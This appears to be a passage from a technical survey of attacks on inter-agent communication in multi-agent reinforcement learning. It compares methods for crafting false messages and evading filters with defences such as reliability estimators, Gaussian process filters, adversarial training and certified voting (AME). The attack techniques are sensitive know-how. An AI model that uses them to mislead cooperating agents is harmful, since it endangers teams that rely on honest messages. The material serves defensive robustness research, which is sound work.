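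Suppose car A's own scores are 0 for advancing and 1 for braking, so without a message it advances with probability 0.27. A false message adds 3 to the score for advancing. At full weight, the totals are 3 and 1, and A advances with probability 0.88. If the estimator gives the message a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.3 and 1, and the probability falls to 0.33.

The estimator learns to recognise useful messages, which are not always true. In its training data, a message is labelled reliable if it gives an above-average score to the action that the receiver would most probably have chosen without interference. An altered message can therefore be labelled reliable and an unaltered one unreliable. This makes sense when the goal is reward, because a false message that supports the right action does no immediate harm. But it makes the estimator's weights a poor guide to which sender an attacker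 has taken over.

Yu and colleagues trained the estimator on about 300,000 examples, some with random messages and others with messages from a gradient attack. They then tested ADMAC in three tasks with five agents each: collecting food, finding a prey, and a treasure hunt in which agents know where their own treasure is but need others to collect it. The four test attacks were

- adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5
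- generating ten random messages and sending the most harmful one
- moving every number in the message by 1 in the harmful direction
- taking five smaller harmful steps of 0.3 each.

Messages in these tasks have entries between −1 and 1, so most of these changes are large. Measured by the number of steps a team needed to finish, ADMAC performed better overall than ordinary TarMAC, adversarial training and voting over subsets of messages. An idealised estimator that made no mistakes did better still, which suggests that recognising harmful messages is the main difficulty. None of the attackers in these experiments was trained over many episodes to evade the estimator, so the experiments do not repeat the test that the filter of Xue and colleagues failed.

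In the traffic example, ADMAC could learn to give a low weight to (6, 1), because A sees B beside the crossing. But it must give the false (1, 0) the same weight as the true one, because A's observation, memory and incoming message are the same in both cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry unique information.

### Comparing senders with one another

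Other senders can supply evidence that the receiver lacks. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses the fact that nearby agents see similar surroundings. If car B reports an empty road and car C, just behind it, reports a queue of traffic, at least one report is probably false.

In their system, each message is a learned summary of what the sender sees, with a measure of uncertainty for every number. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how quantities vary together across space, describes how similar two summaries should be, given the relative positions of their senders. The receiver then compares three explanations for each message:

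- The sender is telling the truth, so its message should agree with those of its neighbours to the expected degree.
- The sender is telling a plausible lie, which describes a scene that could exist but has nothing to do with its real surroundings.
- The sender is telling an implausible lie, which describes a scene unlike any in the training data.

Bayes' theorem turns these comparisons into a probability that the sender is truthful, and the receiver multiplies the message's influence by that probability.

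Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter against four kinds of attacker. A *faulty* agent has no aim. A *naive* agent has learned to mislead but does not expect a filter. A *cautious* agent suspects there is a filter and keeps its messages within the normal range. An *omniscient* agent knows the exact filter and trains against it.

In the first experiment, six agents each saw a 9 by 9 patch of a small picture and had to decide whether the picture showed an aeroplane or a car. One agent could be an attacker. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

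| Filter | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Rejects messages of large magnitude | 72.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 56.3 | – |
| Checks whether each message is plausible on its own | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Gaussian process | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

The magnitude check worked well against the naive attacker but hardly at all against the cautious one, whose messages it accepted at full weight. Cautious and omniscient attackers vary from row to row because they respond to different filters, but the omniscient attacker against the individual plausibility check is the same as the cautious attacker against the Gaussian process. This attacker reduced accuracy to 54.0 per cent against the plausibility check, which could barely detect its messages, but only to 73.5 per cent against the Gaussian process,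 which detected them easily.

The receiver also has to assume a maximum number of attackers. In a team of eight with three cautious attackers, accuracy was 70.7 per cent when the filter allowed for three and 52.2 per cent when it allowed for only one. Allowing for too many attackers reduced accuracy much less. With a single attacker, accuracy was 76.8 per cent when the filter allowed for one and 75.1 per cent when it allowed for three.

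In the second experiment, Mitchell and colleagues returned to the task in which six agents, one of them self-interested, explore a grid. Without a filter, a naive attacker reduced the area the whole team had covered by an early checkpoint to 64 per cent of what a fully cooperative team covered. The filter raised this to 92 per cent, and the researchers attribute the remaining loss to the attacker's movements rather than its messages. Against an omniscient attacker, the team with the filter covered 80 per cent.

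Replacing the sum of the incoming messages with their median cut coverage to 71 per cent even without an attacker, because the median discarded most of the honest information as well. The Gaussian process barely reduced coverage when there was no attacker.

No filter can catch every attacker while doing negligible harm to an honest team, because a capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as necessary. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a filter by the damage the strongest undetected attack does. They also suggest checking a sender's past messages and whether its behaviour matches what it claims to see. Both checks would restrict an omniscient attacker, which would have to keep its false messages consistent over time and with its own movements.

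### Do changes of meaning go unnoticed?

Sun and colleagues argue that communication attacks can be stealthy because a misleading message may make sense and have the same form as an honest one. For example, an attacker could replace one demand report with another valid one. This is a good argument against tests of form and range. A human study by Franzmeyer and colleagues offers some indirect support. They say their attacks were hard to spot because the altered observations still seemed to follow the normal physics of the scene.

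But the detection method that Sun and colleagues describe in an appendix might catch such messages through their effects. It uses a policy that reads only one message at a time. For each sender *j*, the receiver works out the action aⱼ that it would take on the basis of its own history and that sender's message alone. The sender's action bias is

βⱼ = ‖ aⱼ − median of all the suggested actions ‖₁,

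where ‖ · ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the action is a speed from 0 to 10, six honest messages suggest speeds of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and two false ones suggest 9 and 10. The median is 1. The honest messages have biases of 0 or 1, and the false ones have biases of 8 and 9.

Sun and colleagues ran the policy for twenty episodes with two hacked agents and six benign ones, and averaged each sender's bias. Both hacked agents had larger averages than any of the benign ones. A message that is valid in form can therefore still be detected from the action it suggests. An altered message must change what the victim does to cause harm, and a large change is easier to notice.

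The experiment is small and does not establish that semantic alterations are easy to detect. The appendix does not identify the environment or the attack that produced the messages, so they may not have been valid messages with a false meaning. It also reports averages over twenty episodes, and a victim may have acted on many false messages by then. It does not report how often the test would wrongly flag an honest sender from a single message.

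An honest message can be mistaken for an altered one when its sender knows something that the others do not. If seven cars report a clear road and an eighth has seen a pedestrian, the eighth car's message favors braking while the others favor driving on. Its message has the largest action bias, so a receiver that removed the outlier would lose the only warning about the pedestrian. Similarly, in the crossing example, only B knows whether it is about to advance.

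The same agents also stayed hacked throughout. Suppose an attacker instead switches between senders and alters a quarter of each one's messages. If false messages have an average bias of 8 and honest ones 0.5, every sender's average bias is about 2.4. These averages no longer distinguish one sender from another, although individual false messages still stand out.

An attacker who knows of the test can make its messages less extreme. In the speed example, a false message that suggests a speed of 2 has a bias of 1, no higher than that of some honest messages. An attacker could train for this by adding a penalty for action bias to its objective, as Xue and colleagues do for distance. Sun and colleagues did not test such an attacker. The restriction might make the attack nearly harmless where small errors do little damage, but moving one extra cell at a crossing can cause a collision.

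## How an altered message becomes lost reward

An altered message reduces the team's reward only if it changes an agent's action. The victim's policy turns the message into an action, the action helps determine the next state, and the rewards from then on determine the return. An attack can fail at any of these points, so the size of the change to a message is a poor predictor of how much reward the team will lose.

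### From message to return

Suppose a car's Q-values (its estimates of expected return) are −10 for advancing into a crossing and −1 for braking. An attacker alters a message, which raises the Q-value for advancing to −4. Despite this large change, the car still brakes, so the attack achieves nothing. To change the action, the attacker has to make the Q-value for advancing higher than the one for braking.

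Even a changed action may do little harm. If the junction is empty, a car that brakes for no reason loses only a little time. Teammates can also limit the damage, for example when another car still has room to stop.

To measure the harm, let V(s) be the return the victim can expect from state *s* if all messages are honest. Let Q(s, a) be the return it can expect if it takes action *a* now and receives honest messages afterwards. The action then costs V(s) − Q(s, a). If altered messages affect only the victim's current action, a standard result in reinforcement learning gives the total:

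return lost = average over attacked episodes of Σₜ γᵗ [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Without discounting, thirty wrong actions that each lower the return by 0.01 lower it by 0.3 in total, while a single wrong action that causes a collision lowers it by about 10. The average is over attacked episodes because an attack also changes which states occur. For example, a car delayed at one junction reaches the next one in different traffic.

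The formula leaves out two ways a false message can do harm. The victim may remember it and act on it several steps later, or pass it on and mislead a teammate.

The reward lost by an action can also be negative, because V(s) is the return of the policy the victim learned, which may be far from the best possible. If the victim was about to make a mistake, a false message may prevent it.

### Why the worst attacker has to learn

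A frozen victim is, for the attacker, just another part of the environment. When the attacker delivers a set of messages m̃ in state *s*, the next state s′ has probability

P′(s′ | s, m̃) = Σₐ π(a | τ, m̃) P(s′ | s, a).

Here P gives the probability of the next state after each action and accounts for the other agents' behaviour. Neither π nor P changes during the attack, so P′ is a fixed rule that the attacker can learn by trial and error. The attacker can use the same algorithms that trained the victim, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own. If the victim were still learning, P′ would keep changing and would be harder to learn.

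An attacker needs to consider long-term reward because much of the harm comes late. In the food task of Sun and colleagues, the penalty of 0.5 points per step for uneaten food is the same whichever way the agent moves. An attacker that considers only the next reward therefore has no reason to send the victim away from its food. But a 40-step detour reduces the victim's reward by 20 points. A learning attacker discovers this because it receives credit for everything that follows a message.

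An attacker with access to the victim's Q-values can estimate some of a lie's later effects without training, since a Q-value already includes later rewards. However, these Q-values predict returns on the assumption that later messages will be honest. For example, suppose a car can take either of two roads, with expected returns of −1.00 and −1.05, and the second has a blind crossing where the car depends on messages. According to the Q-values, diverting the car to the second road lowers its return by only 0.05. If the attacker can also lie at the crossing, the diversion sets up a collision that lowers the return by another 10. A learning attacker can discover this sequence, but one that evaluates each step separately would probably skip the first lie because the predicted loss is so small.

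Sun and colleagues trained their attacker for the food task with the same algorithm and settings as the agents, which means 500 rounds of 4,000 steps, or two million steps in total. The attacker chooses messages based on its own observation, not the victim's. An attacker that could also see what the victim sees might do more damage, which is another reason the trained attacker may fall short of the true worst case.

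Standen, Kim and Szabo object that learned attacks need a lot of computing power and work only against the target they were trained on. Their own attacks need no training and use the victim's Q-values to choose when and whom to attack, with the limitation described above. The StarCraft attack of Lin and colleagues does need training, to learn which actions hurt the team.

### Five environments and one budget

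*Finding the Weakest Link* tested these attacks in five simulated environments, all with an l_2 budget of 1.

- **Navigation.** Three agents with a limited view look for one location. The team's reward at each step is −0.05 when no agent has reached it and 0.15 when all three have.
- **Orthogonal predator-prey.** Three predators on a grid have to cooperate to catch six prey that move at random. A catch earns 10 points, and each predator that tries to catch something and fails costs the team 0.5.
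- **Diagonal predator-prey.** The task is the same, but the animals can also move diagonally and their positions are not tied to a grid.
- **Small traffic junction.** Up to five cars share one junction, with the usual penalties for collisions and time on the road.
- **Large traffic junction.** Up to 20 cars share four junctions under the same rules.

In each environment, Standen, Kim and Szabo attacked two teams, one whose members shared their full observations and one whose members communicated by RIAL. They attacked at roughly 25, 50 or 75 per cent of steps. These rates are approximate because each attack changes what happens next, including how often the conditions for another attack arise.

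The table compares the average reward per episode without an attack with the lowest average under any attack at any rate.

| Environment | Shared observations, no attack | Shared observations, worst attack | RIAL, no attack | RIAL, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Orthogonal predator-prey | 42.4 | 30.3 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Diagonal predator-prey | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
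| Small traffic junction | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.25 |
| Large traffic junction | −28.2 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −32.8 |

Similar falls in reward can have different causes. In orthogonal predator-prey, one attack on the team with shared observations cut the reward from 42.4 to 31.4. The average catch fell only from 4.68 to 4.24 prey, which accounts for 4.4 of the 11 points lost. By the reward formula, the other 6.6 points came from about 13 extra failed attempts. In the diagonal version, the worst attack cut the average catch from 3.96 to 2.39 prey, so most of the loss came from prey that escaped.

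### Changed actions that cost nothing

The attacks on the small traffic junction show that the number of changed actions can matter very little. The next table gives results for the team with shared observations at the highest attack rate. The first four attacks use timing rules from earlier work on single agents, which Standen, Kim and Szabo extended to choose the victim as well. They designed the last attack themselves.

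| Attack | Attacked steps where the victim's action changed | Collisions per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01 | −1.33 |
| Max-Min Ratio | 100% | 0.01 | −1.48 |
| Negative Skew | 100% | 0.03 | −1.59 |
| Maximum Logit | 92% | 0.20 | −3.65 |
| Strategically-Timed | 54% | 1.48 | −16.64 |
| Gradient-based, maximum loss | 63% | 1.64 | −18.3 |

Max-Min Ratio and the gradient-based attack had the same budget and target rate. Max-Min Ratio changed the victim's action every time but reduced the team's reward by only 0.15 points. The gradient-based attack succeeded less often but reduced the reward by about 17 points.

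Each timing rule calculates a score from an agent's Q-values. The attacker picks the agent with the highest score and attacks if that score exceeds a threshold. A likely explanation for the results is that some of these scores tend to be higher when little is at stake. For example, if a car's Q-values for its two actions are −1.05 and −1.10, its choice hardly matters. The choice matters much more for a car whose Q-values are −1.05 for braking and −10 for driving into a collision.

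| Rule | Score | Choice hardly matters | Collision ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically-Timed | Highest Q-value minus lowest | 0.05 | 8.95 |
| Maximum Logit | Highest Q-value | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| Max-Min Ratio | Highest / (1 + lowest) | 10.5 | 0.12 |
| Negative Skew | 3 × (mean − median) / standard deviation | 0 | 0 |

Max-Min Ratio picks the first car, whose action is easy to change because its two values are close. The ratio makes more sense when Q-values are positive, but rewards in the traffic task are never positive. Negative Skew is always zero when an agent has two actions, because the mean and the median of two numbers are the same. Maximum Logit gives both cars the same score. Only Strategically-Timed picks the car that is about to collide. These values are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the results.

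### Changing the loss function

In the gradient-based attacks, the attacker instead chooses a victim by calculating how strongly each incoming message affects a loss that the attacker wants to increase. The attacker ranks the messages by this effect and selects the top *k*. It then picks the agent whose selected messages have the largest total effect and attacks when that total exceeds a threshold.

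The loss function also guides the search for the altered message. Standen, Kim and Szabo compared three, all of which turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

- The **untargeted loss** makes the victim's original action less likely.
- The **maximum loss** makes the action with the lowest Q-value more likely.
- The **weighted loss** makes every other action more likely, with more weight on worse actions. If the Q-values are 5, 4 and 0, the second action gets a weight of 1/6 and the third 5/6.

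On the large traffic junction with shared observations and the middle attack rate, the team scored −28.2 without an attack and −31.7 under the untargeted loss. Under the maximum loss it scored −218.4, with about 18 collisions per episode instead of 0.14.

Standen, Kim and Szabo avoid the untargeted loss because it may lead the victim to another action with a similar outcome. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because a car with shared observations has only two actions, stop and go. Making one less likely makes the other more likely, so the targeted and untargeted losses push the message in the same direction.

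But the losses differ in which cars they select. For two actions, the strength of a message's effect works out as

untargeted loss: p(worse action) × g
maximum loss: p(better action) × g

where *g* measures how strongly the message affects the gap between the two Q-values. For the car whose choice hardly matters, both probabilities are close to one half. For the car with a collision ahead, the softmax gives the worse action a probability of about 0.0001. If *g* is the same for both cars, the untargeted loss therefore selects the first car and the maximum loss selects the second.

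This would also explain why the choice of loss mattered less at the small junction, where the middle-rate scores were −7.48 and −9.82. With up to 20 cars on the road, the untargeted loss can almost always select one whose choice hardly matters, but with five or fewer it more often has to select one whose choice matters. The maximum and weighted losses are mathematically the same for two actions, and their results were fairly close at both junctions, with neither consistently ahead.

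The original argument is stronger when agents have more actions. A predator that can move diagonally often has several ways to approach its prey, so a changed action may serve it equally well. In diagonal predator-prey at the highest rate, the team scored 26.7 under the untargeted loss and 17.1 under the weighted loss. In the orthogonal version, however, the untargeted loss was slightly more effective than the other two.

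Which messages were altered mattered less than which loss was used. At the large junction with the maximum loss, altering randomly chosen messages did about as much damage as altering the top-ranked ones (−227.7 against −218.4). At the small junction, choosing messages by rank instead of at random lowered the score from −7.52 to −9.82. Standen, Kim and Szabo report that ranking matched or beat random selection in 29 of 30 scenarios.

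More frequent attacks did not always hurt the team more. At the large junction, raising the attack rate from the middle to the highest level lowered the team's score from −188.7 to −261.1 under Strategically-Timed, but raised it from −218.4 to −177.6 under the maximum loss. No method was best in every scenario. In the conference version of *Finding the Weakest Link*, the gradient-based attacks had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, where they improved on the earlier methods by 42 per cent on average.

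An epsilon of 1 is therefore a poor predictor of expected damage, even when two attacks also have the same rate. The norm bound is still a coherent threat model, because a defender who wants protection against every attack within it has to prepare for the −261.1 result. The −31.7 result shows only that one attacker searched badly. But researchers who test a team with a single weak attack may wrongly conclude that it is robust. The fraction of changed actions is easier to measure than lost reward, but using it at the traffic junctions would have made this mistake more likely.

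### Attacks that helped the team

In the navigation task, most attacks at the lowest rate improved the team's performance. With shared observations, the reward rose from 1.56 to as much as 2.04, and the average number of agents that reached the goal rose from 2.7 to 2.89 out of three. One attack raised the RIAL team's reward from 0.68 to 1.38. At the highest rate, nearly all attacks lowered the reward of both teams.

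Standen, Kim and Szabo attribute the gains to local optima, which are policies that no small change improves but that are far from the best. An agent might move back and forth between two cells without finding the goal until a false message makes it do something else. More frequent false messages would also disturb agents that were on the right path.

These gains are a problem for the attacks as well as for the teams. The maximum and weighted losses assume that the victim's Q-values accurately predict the outcome of each action. If they are wrong, the action with the lowest Q-value may be harmless or even helpful. Standen, Kim and Szabo acknowledge that the evidence does not support their assumption that the agents were well trained. An attacker that learns from the actual reward does not need the victim's estimates to be accurate.

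### How robust is RIAL?

The RIAL teams lost much less reward than the teams that shared observations. No attack significantly reduced the number of prey caught or raised the number of collisions at the small junction. When the Max-Min Ratio attack changed 61 per cent of the victim's actions at that junction, the team scored −1.78, slightly better than its −1.85 without an attack.

This is encouraging only for small disturbances. Standen, Kim and Szabo note that if receivers round each message to the nearest valid one, an attacker's only remaining option is to replace one codeword with another. A budget of 1 is too small to do that in RIAL, so the experiments do not show how much reward a RIAL team loses when a car receives the wrong codeword.

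The RIAL agents may also have learned to rely less on messages. An agent that ignores its messages is unaffected by any change in them. A comparison with teams that had no communication would help settle this, but the experiments did not include one. The two methods also use messages of different lengths and scales, so a budget of 1 may be a larger disturbance for one method than for the other.

One result at the large junction does not fit the simple account in which an altered message changes the victim's action and so lowers the reward. Under Max-Min Ratio at the highest rate, the share of changed actions was zero to two decimal places, yet collisions rose from 0.16 to 0.67 per episode and the reward fell from −25.8 to −32.8. RIAL agents choose outgoing messages as well as driving actions. If the measure counts only driving actions, the attack may have led the victim to send bad messages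 that caused other cars to crash. *Finding the Weakest Link* does not explain the result, and the explanation given here is a guess.

### Teams without a defence

Sun and colleagues remove the limit on the size of a change and let the attacker learn. Their agents without a defense against false messages learned to use every message they receive. The three tasks differ in how quickly a mistake affects the reward.

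In **FoodCollector**, agents search for food on a map with a large obstacle in the middle. The agents, the food and some poison start at random positions. In one version an agent chooses among eight directions or stays still, and in another it sets its acceleration. An agent loses one point for touching poison. Apart from this penalty, nearly all the harm from a false message comes later, as extra time spent searching.

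In **InventoryManager**, a distributor starts each step by ordering more stock or discarding some, and is then penalized for any mismatch with demand. A false report leads to a bad order and an immediate penalty. The distributor can correct the order at the next step if it has better information by then, so most of the harm occurs in the same step as the false report. An attacker that looked only one step ahead would probably do nearly as well as one that planned further.

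**The image task** uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nine agents each see a 5-by-5-pixel patch of a 28-by-28-pixel image. They move around the image and exchange messages for five steps, then combine their predictions of the digit. The only reward comes after the last step. A false message can distort an agent's memory, send the agent to an uninformative part of the image and affect the messages it sends to others before the attacker finds out whether the attack has worked.

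The image task is the only one in which training determined what the messages contain. A person designed the message format in FoodCollector and InventoryManager, so the evidence from those tasks concerns trust in messages with a designed format. It may not carry over to codes that agents invent.

Sun and colleagues compared learned attackers with simpler ones that follow a fixed rule, such as Swap. For FoodCollector and InventoryManager, they report the victim's own reward, averaged over five training runs. They show the rewards only in graphs, so the size of the losses is hard to state precisely, but they describe the drop for undefended agents as drastic.

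Under strong learned attackers, the undefended victims sometimes did worse than agents that had never communicated. Training on honest messages had given the victims less reason to learn to act without them. The comparison with non-communicating agents covers FoodCollector and InventoryManager but not the image task, where the content of the messages was learned.

In the image task, the attacker altered messages to every agent instead of to a single victim. Random messages did moderate harm when they replaced a few of the eight that each agent received, but much more when they replaced six. This is to be expected because the network averages incoming messages before using them, so one random message among eight has limited influence, and several random ones partly cancel out.

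Learned attackers significantly reduced both classification precision and recall. They had the same access to messages as the random attackers, but averaging protects less against messages that all push in the same harmful direction.

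## What each threat model lets a defender guarantee

Tests show how a team performs against the attackers that researchers have tried. A certificate is stronger because it is a proved lower bound on behaviour or return for every attack within a stated threat model. The proof relies on the limits that the threat model places on the attacker, so a defender who assumes that most messages arrive intact can prove different things from one who assumes small changes to all of them.

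### Practising against an attacker

Adversarial training offers no certificate. It lets the victim practise against an attacker, and the two take turns to learn. The attacker first trains against a fixed victim until it finds harmful messages, and then the victim trains against the fixed attacker. The aim is a policy π that solves

max over π of min over ν of E[ return of π under attack ν ],

although taking turns may not lead to the solution.

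Training the victim against attacks works well for small changes if one response is right for every permitted version of a message. Suppose a teammate sends 1 for "clear" and −1 for "blocked", and the victim drives on only if the number exceeds 0.95. An attacker who can shift the number by 0.1 can turn 1 into 0.9 and make the victim stop. Training teaches the victim to move its threshold towards 0, where such shifts no longer change its decision. But no threshold helps against an attacker who can turn −1 into 1. The victim then has to compare the message with other messages or with its own observations, which is much harder to learn.

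Sun and colleagues tried adversarial training against attackers who could rewrite two messages in any way. In the food task, attacker and victim swapped roles every 200 rounds of training, for ten iterations. The resulting agents were no more robust than agents without a defence, and they too sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. Sun and colleagues suggest three reasons, all of them hypotheses:

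- The team has many agents.
- The victim does not know which messages are false.
- The changes are relatively large.

These explanations are plausible. With eight incoming messages, for instance, the two false ones could be any of 28 pairs. But no experiment varied one factor while holding the others fixed. The victim may also have learned to beat only its latest opponent, in which case training against more varied opponents should help.

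### Varied attackers and closed channels

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* introduced MA3C, a method that trains a team against learned attackers. The attackers can change every message in the team, but only within a norm bound. If nine agents each send an eight-number message to every other agent, a single attacker would have to choose 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 numbers at every step. MA3C instead uses nine cooperating attackers, each of which alters one agent's outgoing messages. In two tasks, attackers trained this way did more damage than a single network that controlled every channel.

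MA3C keeps a population of these attacking teams, 20 by default. A neural network summarises how the victims behave under each one. A new attacking team replaces the oldest if the victims behave differently enough under it than under the existing teams. Otherwise, MA3C keeps the stronger of the new team and its closest match. The victims practise against a random member of the population in each episode. In one StarCraft task, an attacking team transmitted a false enemy position that sent two fighters to the wrong place, so the norm bound was loose enough to let attackers change what a message meant.

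The tests used new attackers that no defence had trained against. In a task where agents must leave hallways of different lengths at the same moment, the undefended team's success rate fell to zero. Training on random noise helped little, and success still fell by 87 percentage points. Training against past versions of a single attacker worked better, but in several tasks it reduced performance when there was no attack. MA3C matched or beat these methods, but it did worse when the rule that keeps its attackers different from one another was removed.

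All the methods did worse when attackers exceeded the norm bound used in training. MA3C still had the highest win rate in the StarCraft task, but it has no proven guarantee, even against attacks within its bound.

In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams against an adversary that closes channels instead of altering messages. They studied two methods, T2MAC and I2C, in which agents learn whom to talk to. With T2MAC, 30 per cent of the channels carried nearly 70 per cent of the communication, so losing a few channels could severely impair the team.

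Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary to find these channels. The adversary is rewarded for lowering the team's reward and for closing fewer channels, so it has to learn which ones matter. The team then retrains with those channels closed and learns to use others. Under learned attacks, T2MAC was 47.9 to 81.9 per cent more robust with DMAC than with two other defences, and I2C was 54.4 to 99.0 per cent more robust. Under attacks that follow fixed rules, the gains were 37.9 to 90.5 per cent for T2MAC and 38.3 to 117.7 per cent for I2C. DMAC also performed best without an attack.

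These percentages compare DMAC with other defences and do not measure how much reward the team still lost. Closing a channel also usually does less harm than sending a false message. Still, a team that spreads its information over more channels has more honest messages to compare when one is false.

### Voting over small sets of messages

Sun and colleagues rely on such overlap in their own defence, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME). It works as follows:

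1. The designer chooses a number *k*, smaller than the number of messages an agent receives.
2. During training, the policy receives its own history and *k* randomly chosen messages at each step. No attacker takes part.
3. After deployment, the agent runs the same policy on every possible set of *k* messages. Each set yields one suggested action.
4. If the actions come from a list, the agent takes the most common suggestion. If an action consists of continuous numbers, the agent takes the median of the suggestions for each number separately.

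With nine agents, the victim receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, the other six form 15 benign pairs, and the remaining 13 pairs each contain at least one false message. In the worst case, the attacker controls all 13 of their votes. An action with 14 votes therefore has a vote from at least one benign pair.

In general, AME certifies the winning action if its votes exceed

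(N − 1 choose k) − (N − 1 − C choose k),

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *n*. The victim can check this at every step without knowing which messages are false, as long as it has an upper limit on C.

If all 15 benign pairs agree, the attacker cannot change the outcome. But if they split eight to seven between two good actions, the attacker's 13 votes can elect a bad one. No action then reaches 14 votes, so the victim can detect that it has no certificate, but it still has to act.

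The median instead requires benign sets to outnumber contaminated ones. The table shows how both conditions depend on *k* when two of eight messages are false.

| k | All sets | Benign sets | Contaminated sets | Votes that certify a listed action | Benign majority for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 13 | 14 | Yes |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 36 | 37 | No |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 55 | 56 | No |

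With *k* = 3, only 20 of the 56 sets are benign, so an attacker who controls the other 36 can control the median. For listed actions, a certificate needs 37 votes and the benign sets supply at most 20, so the attacker can always prevent one.

A smaller *k* gives stronger guarantees but gives the policy fewer messages at once. In the food task, reward without an attack rose with *k*. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest *k* at which most message sets are benign. For nine agents, that is *k* = 3 against one false message, *k* = 2 against two and *k* = 1 against three. At *k* = 1, the policy receives only one message at a time, so it cannot combine facts from two teammates.

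Removing a false message before the vote allows a larger *k*. With 30 agents and three false messages, the largest suitable *k* is 5. If a detector removes one of the false messages, *k* can rise to 8. If it removes an honest message instead, all three false ones remain among the 28 messages left, and only about 35 per cent of the sets of eight are benign. The larger *k* is unsafe in that case, so the certificate depends on a detector that has no guarantee of its own.

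### What a certified action can still do

AME guarantees that at least one benign set supports the certified action, but most benign sets may support a different one. Suppose 13 of the 15 benign pairs support braking and two support driving on. If the attacker makes all 13 contaminated pairs support driving on, that action wins by 15 votes to 13. The certificate is still valid, even though the attacker has overridden a large majority of the benign pairs.

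For continuous actions, each component of the chosen action lies between the lowest and highest values obtained from sets of benign messages. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car for which benign messages lead to a speed of 40 or 50 miles per hour, so 45 is also safe. They acknowledge that an action within the range can be unsafe in extreme cases.

The risk is greater when an action has several components, because AME takes the median of each one separately. Suppose an agent has an obstacle to its north-east. Eight benign pairs produce the action (1, 0), which accelerates the agent east, and seven produce (0, 1), which accelerates it north. If the 13 contaminated pairs all produce (1, 1), the median of each component is 1, so the agent accelerates north-east into the obstacle, although no benign pair produced that action. If they all produce (−1, −1) instead, both medians are 0 and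 the agent does not accelerate.

### From certified actions to certified return

For listed actions, the bound on return is

lowest return of AME under attack ≥ lowest return of the same policy with random benign sets.

The guarantee applies if the winning action has enough votes at every step. Each certified action is then one that the policy would have taken after seeing some set of benign messages, so an unattacked policy could have produced the same episode by drawing those sets.

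The right-hand side is the worst possible return, not the average. Consider a 50-step task in which two of the 28 benign pairs lead to an action that loses one point. An unattacked policy that draws one pair at random per step loses 50 × 2/28, or about 3.6 points, on average. In the worst episode, it draws a bad pair at every step and loses 50 points. An attacker who alters two messages and leaves both bad pairs intact can add 13 votes to the bad pairs' two at every step, so the bad action wins 15 to 13. The victim then loses all 50 points, which the certificate allows.

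Sun and colleagues say that attacks within their threat model cannot reduce the reward of an agent trained with AME. The example shows that their formal result is weaker. They also suggest estimating the worst return by running the policy during training. In this example, ordinary runs would almost never include the 50-point loss, so the estimate would be far too optimistic.

For continuous actions, the bound is

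V_attacked(s) ≥ V_clean(s) − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

V_clean(s) is the expected return from state *s* when the policy receives random benign sets, and V_attacked(s) is AME's expected return under attack. V_max is the largest absolute value of any expected return. ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the range that benign sets suggest, and ε_P is the largest total difference in next-state probabilities between two such actions. Both are zero if all benign sets suggest the same action, so the guaranteed loss depends on how much benign advice differs.

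The bound is often too loose to be useful. Take an agent that loses 0.5 points per step until it finds its food, with γ = 0.99. Its return lies between −50 and 0, so V_max is 50. Every move costs the same, so ε_R is zero. Even if ε_P is only 0.01, the bound permits a loss of

0.99 × 50 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 49.5 points.

An agent with a normal return of −5 is then guaranteed a return of at least −54.5, which is below the lowest return the task allows.

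In a deterministic environment, two actions that lead to even slightly different positions have no next state in common, so ε_P takes its maximum value of 2 and the permitted loss is 9,900 points. Sun and colleagues say the gap is small when the environment is relatively smooth, but ε_P does not measure how close two next states are. A proof that used this closeness might give a tighter bound.

Running the policy on every set can also take too long in a large team. AME can instead use a random sample of sets, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. With two false messages among eight, a single random pair is benign 54 per cent of the time. With five random pairs, benign ones form a majority 57 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues criticise an earlier defence for images because the probability of its guarantee would fall over a sequence of decisions, but the sampled version of AME has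 the same weakness. In the food task, though, AME with a single random pair still earned much more under attack than the undefended agents.

### When only one teammate knows

Voting, like a test for outliers, can suppress a true warning that only one teammate can give. With eight messages, the warning appears in seven of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 pairs can outvote those seven even when every message is honest. Increasing *k* to 4 would put the warning in half the sets, but a single false message would also contaminate half of them.

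Two sets of experiments show how much this can hurt performance. In the Gold Panner task, three agents must meet at a piece of gold that only one of them can see at first. According to *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, AME performed very badly there, probably because it left out vital messages. The minority assumption also rules out any attack when an agent receives only two messages, so AME provided no guarantee to make up for the poor performance.

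Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, added AME to MAIC, a method in which agents send each other suggestions about actions. In a version of the hallway task without noise, MAIC succeeded in every episode, but with AME it succeeded in only 5.3 per cent. In one StarCraft battle without an attack, AME lowered MAIC's win rate only from 78.8 to 77.8 per cent. The agents' information presumably overlaps more in the battle, while in the hallways each agent has to know where the others are.

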